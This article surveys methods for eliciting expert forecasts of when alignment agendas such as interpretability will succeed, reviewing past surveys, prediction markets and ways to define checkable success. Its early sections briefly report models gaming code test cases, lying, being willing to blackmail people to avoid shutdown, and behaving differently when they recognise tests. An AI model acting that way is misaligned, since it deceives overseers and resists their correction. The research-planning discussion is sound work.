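# Asking Experts When Alignment Problems Will Be Solved: Methods, Biases and Track Record

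## What a time-to-success estimate is and why experts are asked

A time-to-success estimate is a judgment about when a research programme will reach a stated goal, given as probabilities attached to dates. Scientists have been asked for decades when fusion power will arrive and, more recently, when quantum computers will be able to break today's encryption. In artificial intelligence, the goal is alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot check the work directly. Alignment researchers split this goal into research agendas, each aimed at one stated problem. The estimate concerns when a single agenda will meet its criterion for success, if it ever does.

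Much of alignment is already practical engineering. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, lists faults in the models of early 2025. One gamed the test cases for its code, another lied often, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Developers can find such faults by reading what a model wrote, and can then train them away. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post based on intuition, says that by several measures models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. The harder part of alignment begins when people can no longer find faults by reading a model's output. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, divides this part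 into two problems. People will have to oversee systems smarter than themselves, and make sure that a model which behaves well where they can check it also behaves well where they cannot.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but they almost never understand the mechanisms that the training produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts these mechanisms as understood only if researchers can use their knowledge of them to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Researchers usually break the network into parts, propose what each part does and then test the proposal. The first step is difficult. Single neurons are the wrong parts to use, despite being the obvious choice, because they seem to respond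 to several kinds of feature at once. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it comes near most of its goals. Interpretability is attractive for alignment because a capable model may get better at feigning good behaviour during tests, but Hubinger sees no clear reason why it should also get better at not thinking about the pretence.

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem as supplying accurate training signals for tasks too complex for a person to understand and verify. In debate, one family of methods, AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge who could not settle it alone. Results so far come from limited settings, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports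 no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### The decision that the estimate serves

Most people who want to know when an alignment problem will be solved have money or staff to allocate. A philanthropic funder may be choosing between a ten-year interpretability programme and a project that would yield something usable in two years. A laboratory may be deciding how many researchers to reassign. Both want to know whether the research can produce useful results before very capable AI arrives and the problem becomes urgent.

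That deadline may be close. Leike writes that as AI systems do more of AI research, capabilities might improve much faster, leaving little time to work out how to align a superintelligence, a system far more able than any person. Hubinger hopes to hand much of the remaining work to AI systems, but he doubts that laboratories racing each other would have time to do everything at the very end. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concede in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that many of the research investments they discuss would not mature in time to be useful on the shortest credible timelines.

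A funder cannot judge an agenda by its estimated date alone. If interpretability looks likely to arrive late, a funder can still back control, a set of techniques that make it hard for a misaligned model to sabotage the people using it. Hubinger treats control as a second layer of defence in case the other agendas are not ready in time. And if an agenda would succeed early without the grant, the grant achieves little. So the funder needs to know how much the money would change the date, which a plain forecast does not show. Sarma and colleagues make this complaint about forecasts in general. A decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether any action would change that chance, so they want forecasters to answer conditional questions, for instance under different levels of investment. An organiser can do this by asking each expert the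 question twice, once assuming current funding and once assuming triple. The two answers could differ widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, calling the risk from misalignment "very elastic to how much people try".

### Why ask people at all

Forecasters can extend past trends for some quantities in AI. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and predictions of specific years as a weak one. Alignment agendas have no such trend, because extrapolating would require a set of past alignment problems with the dates when work began and succeeded, and researchers have declared very few alignment problems solved.

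The nearest thing to a solved alignment problem is a narrow one. Anthropic built training data aimed at agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions such as blackmail to protect itself or its goals. Leike reports that, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the rate fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's own tests. Models had begun to recognise when they were being tested, although Leike thinks this explains little of the improvement. Anthropic's scalable oversight research spent much of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where nobody can readily mark an answer right or wrong. It made little progress, and he says the team does not really know why. Using the first problem to estimate when the second will be solved would give a badly wrong answer, because researchers could see and count cases of blackmail.

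Experts can fill some of this gap because they know things that no dataset records, such as which approaches failed but were never published, or how far a toy result is from a working system. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in medicine. When evidence on a treatment does not exist or covers the wrong patients, clinicians estimate the missing quantity from what they have seen in practice, or extrapolate from one population to another. An alignment researcher who gives a date is also extrapolating, from today's readable models to future unreadable ones.

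The comparison is too generous to alignment, though, because clinicians have watched patients recover and no one has watched a major alignment agenda finish. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers know about AI but have no special skill in forecasting, that the best forecasters have that skill but no special knowledge of AI, and that no evidence settles which matters more for predicting advanced AI. The experts also disagree with each other. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Hubinger is also pleased with current models, but he thinks the field has yet to meet the problems that would make alignment hard. If a funder consulted only one of them, the answer would depend mostly on which one the funder picked, which is a reason to consult several and to ask each for a full spread of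 dates.

### One expert's view as a distribution

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an interpretability researcher estimates when one research agenda will meet a fixed criterion for success. She gives the probability that it will succeed by the end of each of several years, and the probability that it never will. The numbers are invented.

| End of year | Probability of success by then | Added since the row above |
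|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% | 5% |
| 2030 | 15% | 10% |
| 2035 | 40% | 25% |
| 2040 | 50% | 10% |
| 2050 | 60% | 10% |
| Any later year | 70% | 10% |
| Never | – | 30% |

The right-hand column covers every possibility and adds up to 100%, so it is a probability distribution over dates. Let *T* be the time to success, measured from the date of the question until the agenda meets its criterion. The middle column is *F*(*t*), the probability that *T* is at most *t*. For most quantities *F* reaches 100%, but here it levels off at 70%, and the remaining 30% is the probability that *T* is infinite.

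A quantile is the date by which an expert thinks success has a given probability. This researcher's 15% quantile is the end of 2030. Her 50% quantile, the median, is the end of 2040, a time to success of fourteen years. Quantiles can also fall between rows. If her probability rises evenly from 2030 to 2035, it reaches 25% at the end of 2032. She has no 75% quantile, because there is no year by which she thinks success is 75% likely. An expert who put more than 50% on "never" would have no median.

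If organisers leave out the last row, they get a different answer from the same beliefs. Suppose they ask only when the agenda will succeed, assuming that it does. She gives success a total probability of 70%, so her median is now the date when her column reaches half of that, 35%, which is the end of 2034. That is six years earlier than her median with the last row included.

"Never" can also mean more than one thing. The problem may be too hard for humans to solve. Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty, drawn up by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, that runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a mathematical question that has been open for half a century. He leans towards Apollo and is somewhat sceptical that the problem is as hard as P versus NP, but he does not rule out something close to it. Alternatively, the field may drop the agenda because another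 one has made it unnecessary, which a funder might count as good news. A 30% probability of "never" could reflect either possibility, so the organisers should ask for the reason along with the number.

An interval is a range of dates with a stated probability that the true date falls inside it. For this researcher, the end of 2030 to the end of 2050 is a 45% interval (60% minus 15%). An 80% interval with 10% on either side would begin at the end of 2029 and have no upper end.

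Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an expert is well calibrated, about 40% of the events she gives a 40% chance will happen. One row of a table can't show whether she is well calibrated, because the outcome in 2035 would not prove her 40% right or wrong.

When psychologists have checked many people's intervals against the true values, the intervals have usually been too narrow. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), cites studies in which perhaps as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. He suspects that people hear "95%" as "very likely" and give the range they would have given for 99%. He asked people on one of his courses to imagine driving a taxi passenger to Heathrow, a trip that a map service put at 33 minutes, and to name an upper limit for the journey time. Some began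 with a limit they were 95% confident in, others with one they were "almost sure" of. The first answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. This was a single small sample, as he points out, but the concern also applies to estimates of dates, where a cautious funder often cares most about the outer quantiles.

### Polls, forecasts and structured elicitation

An opinion poll records what people think. If 60% of respondents agree that interpretability is a promising route to safe AI, that figure describes the respondents, and later events can't show it was wrong.

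A forecast attaches a probability to something that an outsider can later check. An example is an answer to the question "What is the probability that, before 2031, an independent team using only interpretability tools will find a hidden goal that developers have planted in a leading AI model?" Someone who answers 60% is making a claim about the world, but it may be a poor one, since anyone can make a forecast in ten seconds and for an audience.

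People often mistake targets for forecasts. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Leike, who was then at the company. The team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years, or by about mid-2027 (AXRP podcast, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Such a target doesn't include a probability, so readers can't tell from it whether 2027 was the team's median estimate.

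Structured elicitation obtains forecasts by a fixed, documented procedure that aims to reduce known biases. O'Hagan stresses that it takes more than asking experts what they think. The event can be the same planted goal, but the question comes in stages: "You have read the criterion and the summary of the evidence. What is the earliest date at which a team could plausibly succeed? The latest? How likely is it that no team ever does? By what date do you give even odds? Please write down your reasons." In many procedures the experts then see one another's answers and may revise their own. Bojke and colleagues pass on the advice to ask for the lower bound, the upper bound and the median separately, because people who must give an interval all at once focus on a narrow set of possibilities. They acknowledge that little experimental evidence supports this or almost any other choice of method,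 so a careful procedure is better seen as a sensible precaution than as a proven way to reduce bias.

Organisers work through an elicitation in a natural order, sometimes returning to earlier steps. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* begins with whether elicitation suits the uncertainty, since a model or a scenario analysis may work better. The organisers then define success so that an outsider could check it, choose the panel, word the question and run the protocol. Afterwards they score the experts on questions with known answers, combine the estimates, compare them with the record of other fields and report the result. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question and a record of the experts' reasoning even for the quickest methods. Its companion volume, *The principles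 and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, identifies the time and staff required as the main weakness of the full procedure.

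## What alignment researchers have been asked so far

No survey appears to have asked alignment researchers when alignment problems will be solved. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier expert surveys in *Expert Survey* and found only ones about governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety. No later survey seems to have asked for dates either. Organisers have instead asked researchers whether they agree with statements about the field, how likely a disaster is and where more money would help. Some of the answers loosely bound the time to success, and one question put to AI researchers in general comes close to asking for a dated forecast for interpretability.

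### Whether alignment arrives before AGI

The largest sample of alignment researchers comes from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. In early 2024 it posted a survey on LessWrong, an online forum where many of these researchers write, and offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each eligible researcher who completed it. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 responses. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research took part, but most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. Because anyone could follow the link, a response rate cannot be calculated. One critic on the forum guessed that the survey had attracted junior people with time to spare, and the organisers answered that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work.

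Respondents first rated their own agreement with each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and later rated how far they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed. One statement read "Current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before we get to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". Respondents also tended to disagree that current research covers the plausible approaches well, and most did not actively expect AGI within five years.

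A respondent who agrees with the "on track" statement expects alignment as a whole to be solved before AGI arrives. Suppose one researcher expects AGI in four years and a solution to alignment in eight, while another expects AGI in twenty years and a solution in forty. Both would disagree with the statement, though their dates for a solution are 32 years apart. A third researcher who expects a solution in fifteen years and AGI in thirty would agree, despite expecting a later solution than the first researcher. A funder therefore can't use the answers to rank researchers by how soon they expect alignment to be solved.

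Together with the AGI item, the statement yields a weak bound. Someone who thinks that alignment will come after AGI, and that AGI is more than five years off, must also think that alignment is more than five years off. For answers from early 2024, that means 2029 at the earliest. The bound holds only for people who gave both answers, and a majority on each item doesn't guarantee that a majority gave both. The organisers have released the anonymised data, so anyone could count how many did. Some of those who did not expect AGI within five years may have ticked the neutral option. A researcher can also think the field is off track today but expect better ideas or more money to put it right, in which case she has said very little about *T*.

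The five-point scale also obscures respondents' probabilities. "Somewhat disagree" could mean a 40% chance that alignment is solved before AGI, or a 10% chance.

Respondents sounded more hopeful when Berg and colleagues asked about significant progress on alignment before AGI, rather than a solution. They were more hopeful than they had expected their peers to be, or at least "explicitly not pessimistic". This is compatible with their less hopeful answers about a solution, because a researcher could believe that interpretability will have improved enormously by the time AGI arrives but still won't be good enough. A survey organiser who asked for the date of "significant progress" and reported it as the date of success would probably be wrong by many years.

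Respondents correctly predicted how their peers rank research directions. Evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and interpretability came top, followed by practical work such as removing deception from models, then plans to have AI systems solve alignment, with theory last. Respondents misjudged their peers on other subjects, wrongly thinking, for example, that most expected AGI within five years. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer write-up that adds a parallel survey of about 250 people in the effective altruism movement, describes alignment researchers as "well-calibrated" because of their correct predictions. This isn't calibration in the forecasting sense, since nobody compared the researchers' views with events. The mistake about AGI suggests that survey organisers shouldn't rely on one well-connected person to tell them what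 the field thinks about dates.

The answers on coverage also matter for dates. If researchers are right that plausible approaches are missing, some of the probability of success lies in approaches that nobody has named yet, and surveys that ask only about interpretability and scalable oversight will miss it. The finding deserves some caution, because AE Studio openly favours neglected approaches and a shortage of coverage suits that preference. The company also found that leaders of alignment organisations were unusually optimistic by temperament, which would matter to anyone choosing a panel.

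All these answers are now more than two years old, and some prominent people have changed their minds. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. We can't infer from one person's revision what the 125 respondents would say today, but repeating the same questions would take little effort and would show whether many others had changed their views in the same direction.

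Surveys of AI researchers in general are a poor substitute for surveys of alignment researchers, because many respondents don't know the alignment research agendas. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. Of the respondents, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, so they would have had to guess at a date for solving it.

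Field asked how far respondents agreed with nine statements about AI risk, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Overall, 42% agreed with that statement, but safety researchers averaged 1.86 on the five-point scale and academics 3.18. Safety researchers made up only 9% of respondents, ten people at most, and most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. The timing question asked when people *should* build AGI, so the answers are preferences rather than forecasts.

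### How likely the research is to fall short

One survey asked for probabilities, which carry more information than statements of agreement. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley passed the survey on to their colleagues.

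For both questions, respondents estimated the probability that the future would be far less valuable than it might have been. The cause was humanity doing too little technical AI safety research in the first question, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended in the second. The median answers were 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers to the first question ranged from about 2% to 98%.

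Neither question contains a date, but the first is about the effect of research effort. In his notes, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that makes a huge effort on technical safety. His example was ten thousand top researchers, running as emulated brains, working on the problem for 200 subjective years before AGI arrives, or two million researcher-years in total. A respondent who answers 20% therefore thinks there is a 20% chance that the research will fall short in a way that vastly more research would have fixed.

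A funder can't do much with this figure. A typical grant pays for perhaps ten researcher-years, and the answer doesn't show what the first ten would achieve compared with the last million. The second question also counts failures that no amount of research would prevent. One respondent gave 26% to the first question and 66% to the second, partly because people might solve alignment and then fail to use the solution, and partly because "maybe solving alignment is impossible". Only the second reason should count toward "never" in a time-to-success distribution.

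Respondents' comments show that their answers depended heavily on how they read the questions, even though they worked on the subject professionally and the notes to the questions were longer than the questions. One answered 15% to the first question and 30% to the second, assuming that researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever built AGI. This person would have given almost the same answer to both if the research had included the careful building of AGI itself. Another answered 50% to the second question but added that the figure was more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading.

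In 2017, Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five named organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the first question in his survey. When he ran the survey, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did so, including 10 of the 15 technical researchers. He thinks the field had shifted since 2017, but also that his estimate was too confident. He warns that people's views may have affected whether they replied, and that some respondents may have been influenced by knowing that he rates the risk highly.

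### What two years and $10 million would buy

O'Brien and colleagues asked about amounts of money closer to what funders spend. Their survey covered 105 sub-areas of AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, starting with researchers who had first-authored key publications in each area, and 53 responded. Respondents picked the broad categories that matched their expertise and rated an average of about five sub-areas each.

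For importance, respondents rated how strongly they agreed that solving a sub-area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that about $10 million more over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements". On both scales, 5 means strong agreement and 3 is neutral. The results for some of the sub-areas closest to alignment were as follows.

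| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language-model reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
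| Iterated distillation and amplification (training a stronger system from a weaker one plus human help) | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |

The summary by O'Brien and colleagues lists eight sub-areas as highly important but not tractable at this scale, all of them either security engineering or deep understanding of models. Their table of the largest gaps between importance and tractability has nine. Iterated distillation and amplification fits neither description, so it is probably the one the summary omits. "Not tractable" is also too strong, because seven of the nine averaged 3.00 or above on tractability, meaning their raters were, on balance, neutral or mildly positive. The averages are fragile in any case, since where three people rated a sub-area, one of them moving a single step would shift the average by a third of a point.

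A tractability rating specifies two years, but it concerns an advance, which can leave most of the problem unsolved. A researcher may strongly agree that $10 million would produce measurable advances in interpretability by 2027 and still put her median date for success at 2045. Low ratings are also hard to interpret. The problem may need more time, more money, or an idea that more funding wouldn't produce any sooner, or other funders may already support the work so well that another $10 million would change little.

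O'Brien and colleagues take the low ratings to mean that these sub-areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. That may be right, but respondents never rated a larger programme. Organisers could test this by asking for the same rating at, say, five years and $100 million. If the rating rose, the obstacle would be scale. If it didn't, the researchers would be saying that they don't know how to solve the problem, and a funder should expect a long wait or a high probability that it is never solved.

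The survey was also designed so that respondents rated subjects they knew. Of the 53, 52 found at least one sub-area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as broad optimism about the opportunities, but people who favour their own line of work would produce the same result, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody could check for this. Respondents could suggest which indicators would best measure progress in each sub-area. These suggestions may be more useful to an organiser than the ratings, because they could be used to define a criterion of success.

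### Questions with a date in them

The closest thing to a dated interpretability forecast comes from a much larger survey of AI researchers in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers given in October 2023 by 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know "the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". Under the question's wording, the AI would have to describe its internal decision-making correctly and in a way that humans can understand.

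Most respondents doubted it, with 26% calling it very unlikely (a probability below 10%) and 35% unlikely (10–40%). Another 20% gave it even odds, 15% thought it likely (60–90%) and 5% very likely (above 90%). Taking the midpoint of each range, the average probability is about 36%, near the top of the "unlikely" range. This average can mislead, because the doubters and the one in five who thought it at least likely may well have had different achievements in mind.

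The same survey also asked whether at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 will be trustworthy in explaining their actions accurately. About 650 people answered, and the median answer was an even chance (40–60%). The two results, perhaps a quarter by 2028 and a half by 2043, shouldn't be plotted as points on one researcher's curve *F*(*t*), because the 2028 question is about typical systems, while the 2043 question only requires some systems to qualify, which is easier. If respondents understood both kinds of explanation alike, they should give typical systems in 2043 no more than an even chance, which would put the median respondent's 50% date for typical systems around 2043 or later.

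This is the closest any of these surveys comes to estimating a time to success, and the figure is shaky. The respondents were AI researchers of all kinds, and Field's results suggest that many know little about the relevant work. An AI system might also explain itself correctly without interpretability research having succeeded, because developers could train it to report its reasons honestly while nobody understands its mechanisms. Or researchers might come to understand the mechanisms, but only through tools that ordinary users can't operate. In 2028, someone will also have to decide whether a model's explanation matches its internal process, and it's hard to see how they could do that without good interpretability tools.

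Grace and colleagues asked for dates elsewhere in the survey. For each of 39 tasks, about 250 respondents gave three pairs of probability and year apiece. One task, explaining AI actions in games, is a narrow skill for an AI system and not an alignment agenda, but the responses show that AI researchers will answer in this form when asked. The method would carry over to interpretability with little change, though organisers would need to allow "never" as an answer.

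In 2026 the research group CaML tried a format closer to what is needed, polling a panel of 15 alignment researchers that included the writer Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. It then opened the same polls to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. Participants gave their credence in each statement as a percentage, considering roughly the next two years unless the statement said otherwise. CaML has announced a report comparing the panel's answers with the readers', but so far the polls are useful mainly for their design.

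The weakness of CaML's statements was their wording. One was that benchmarks will become useless, with a footnote explaining that "useless" means people should no longer treat the results as evidence about how models behave outside testing. One reader wrote that he would have liked to take part but couldn't tell whether this meant 90% of benchmarks or 99.9%, or today's benchmarks or later ones. Depending on the definitions, his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement. He advised clarifying each statement until it could go on Metaculus, a public forecasting site that needs to settle its questions. One participant changed an answer considerably after learning from a comment what a question meant. CaML accepted the concern but replied that making questions clearer may make them less accessible.

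Interviews leave more room for explanation than polls do. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from March 2023 to February 2024, the interviewer asked participants to answer from their own model of the world and not to defer to others. Many expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up language model with some additions, while a smaller group thought it would take larger breakthroughs. A panel that asks only for dates could easily miss this difference, even if it is the only disagreement between two experts whose dates are twenty years apart. A researcher who expects today's kind of model to persist can assume that current interpretability tools will carry over, whereas one who expects a new kind must allow time to rebuild them.

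The table lists what each survey elicited, in order of date.

| Survey | Respondents | What they gave | Time in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk | Risk: probability of a drastically worse future | None |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 (explanation item) | AI researchers, from a sample of 2,778 | Date: a probability band for one year | 2028 |
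| Berg and colleagues, early 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Agreement with statements, and a guess at the community's view | Before AGI; AGI within five years |
| O'Brien and colleagues, December 2024 to March 2025 | 53 of 515 invited specialists | Importance and tractability ratings | Advances within two years, given $10 million |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts, at most ten of them safety researchers | Agreement with statements, and familiarity with concepts | None for alignment |
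| CaML, 2026 | Panel of 15 alignment researchers, plus forum readers | Credence in statements | About two years, unless stated otherwise |

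## Defining "solved" so that a date can be checked

An organiser who asks researchers "When will interpretability be solved?" without defining "solved" will get dates that nobody can check. Suppose one researcher answers 2030 and another 2045, and in 2029 a laboratory publishes a tool that reliably explains most of a large model's answers but fails on the rest. The first researcher can claim to have been right, and the second can reply that explaining most answers was never the goal. They may have agreed about what would happen and disagreed only about what "solved" means.

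Interpretability has no definition of "solved" that organisers could use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of the chance to "succeed at interpretability" before models become overwhelmingly powerful, but he explains success only as understanding the inner workings of AI systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field as the practice of producing causal, falsifiable explanations of neural networks. That definition helps to decide which work counts as interpretability, but it doesn't specify when the problem would be solved.

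Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that nobody has a watertight definition of "full understanding". He thinks this hardly slows the research, because researchers can improve on imperfect measures, just as AI capabilities have advanced without an agreed definition of AGI. He is probably right about research, but a forecaster who gives a date needs to define the end point so that the forecast can be checked.

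A critic who commented on the essay considered several end points. The strictest requires that a person be able to answer any question about an AI system without handing it to another system. The critic thinks this is impossible because a network contains more detail than a person can hold. Unlimited time for each question doesn't help, since the person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. A looser version requires only good arguments, not proof. The critic thinks even that is hard in practice, and wonders why anyone would still call it ambitious. A researcher could consistently answer "never" for the strict version and "2035" for the loose one.

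### The five things to fix

To make a date checkable, organisers have to name the system, the test, the threshold, the judge and the deadline. The earlier question about planted goals, whether an independent team will find a hidden goal in a leading AI model before 2031, sets a deadline but only partly specifies the test. The table shows one way to make the question more precise, using invented details.

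| | Loose version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| System | "A leading AI model" | The most capable model that any of five named developers sold to the public in the year before the test |
| Test | "Find a hidden goal" | The developer trains ten copies and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to plant a goal. The team may study the copies' internal activity, but not their training data or the text they write. It then says which copies have a goal, and what the goal is. |
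| Threshold | None | At least nine of the ten copies right, on two fresh sets in a row |
| Judge | None | Three named people with no ties to the team or the developer, who decide by majority within 90 days |
| Deadline | "Before 2031" | The team finishes by 31 December 2030 and publishes by 30 June 2031 |

The coin tosses are needed because a team that knew every copy had a goal could skip half of the task. A team that guessed would have an 11 in 1,024 chance, or about 1%, of getting nine or more copies right. If twenty teams guessed, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 19%. Requiring two sets in a row reduces that chance to roughly 0.2%. Requiring teams to name the goals makes a lucky pass even less likely, but the question then needs judges, because whether "wants to please the user" is the same goal as "wants high ratings" is a matter of opinion.

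Even a much clearer milestone can lead to disputes. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that any user can write, and the user who wrote a question usually decides the outcome. One Manifold question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was about an annual exam with a set date and official marks, and its description named two people who would settle it. Traders still argued over whether a new model that did well on a past year's exam would count, because one passage in the description required the AI to have been built before that year's exam.

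Organisers can find many of these gaps before the panel meets by giving the judges half a dozen existing interpretability results and asking which would have passed the test. If the judges disagree, the wording isn't ready. If the wording is clarified after the panel has started, experts who answered before the change and those who answered after it will have answered different questions. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a subtle clarification by a question's author can swing the market price enormously.

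### A title that doesn't match its rule

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a sensible system to ask about because it is public and will never change. But anyone who reads only the title of Manifold's market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* will enter the share of the model that researchers understand today. The rule allows no partial answer, because the market resolves YES once the research community widely agrees that it fully understands GPT-2, and stays open until then, with no deadline. In April 2026 the price was 33%, with eight traders. Some of them may have meant that researchers understand a third of GPT-2, and others that there is a one-in-three chance of such a consensus. A commenter pointed out the mismatch and suggested at least changing the title.

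A new title would not fix the rule's other faults. One passage requires understanding the majority of GPT-2's computations, and another requires full understanding. The rule also has no provision for resolving NO, so a trader who is sure that the consensus will never come has no obvious way to win. In theory the price should drift towards 100% whatever traders think of GPT-2, but few people want to tie up their stake for decades. The price was 36% in Manifold's April 2025 listing, with six traders. It has barely moved in a year, either because nothing changed anyone's mind or because hardly anyone was following the market.

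### Depending on one judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, worded his question more carefully. In *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful* on Manifold, he asks whether anyone will by then have found a useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been new to AI researchers and cognitive scientists in 2006. He is asking about the part of a language model's thinking that lets it do what older AI could not.

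The market's description rules out several near misses. Researchers had claimed to find where the model GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, because changing that spot made the model place the tower in Rome. Yudkowsky doesn't count this, since early AI researchers could write such a fact into their programs by hand. He also wouldn't count a standard statistical method that a model had reinvented, or an internal map with spatial coordinates, although he calls the map a potential "mighty triumph". Few organisers write specific exclusions like these, though they are very useful.

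But the outcome depends on his personal judgment, and traders found it hard to predict what he would accept. One asked him for an example of a behaviour that would settle the market if researchers understood it. According to the site's AI-written summary of his comments, his example was the ability to talk like a person. That is a broad capability, and it is hard to tell which finding would count as explaining it.

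The price was 26% in May 2026. Traders who saw a 52% chance of a suitable discovery and a 50% chance that Yudkowsky would accept it would arrive at that price, as would traders who put those chances at 29% and 90%. A funder cares about the chance of a discovery, which can't be worked out from the price alone. Yudkowsky also wrote that the proposition was meant to assert that researchers would not manage this by the end of 2026, so he is judging his own claim. He may be fair, but an expert panel shouldn't have to rely on that.

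Some question-writers have had trouble judging even their own opinions. On another Manifold market, people bet on what its creator would believe about research priorities in 2025. He resolved it NO, which he thought "marginally better" reflected his view, and called it a "very hard question to resolve". Having three judges publish their reasons would not make such a question easy, but if they disagreed, readers could at least see why.

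### Narrow criteria and broad ones

Organisers can avoid most of these disputes by asking a narrow question, but the answer may not matter. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release weights to a model designed to be easily interpretable* specifies a company, an action and a deadline at the end of 2024. It resolved NO, which is little evidence about whether interpretability works.

Another market had a more relevant subject, a list of research problems. In December 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, published 200 concrete open problems in the field. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) opened when 12 of them had existing work. Its creator promised to take the final count from one public document, with a second as a fallback, and to cancel the market if neither could be trusted. After "a bit of coding" he counted 29 problems,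 or 14.5%, and recorded 14%.

The outcome is clear, but the rule is looser than the word "solved" suggests. A problem counted once the document listed existing work on it, even a first attempt, so the count also depended on people keeping the list up to date. In Manifold's September 2024 listing, the price was 23%, or about 46 problems, only a few months before the count came to 29. Traders may have overestimated how much progress researchers would make, or how well the list would be updated.

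The number of listed problems that somebody had worked on rose by 17 in a little over 17 months. At that rate, the remaining 171 would take until about 2039. Somebody would then have worked on every problem that one researcher thought of in 2022, but a funder would still not know whether anyone could detect a deceptive model.

Revenue is another stand-in for "solved". In Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get*, a market on revenue from mechanistic interpretability in 2028, the most popular range was $10 million to $100 million, at 34%. Revenue is easier to measure than understanding, but customers may pay for explanations that are wrong. One of the market's tests for whether work counts as mechanistic interpretability is whether someone can then erase and rewrite large parts of a model while it performs as well as before. That test is closer to what a funder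 wants, though the market's creator concedes that it is a high bar.

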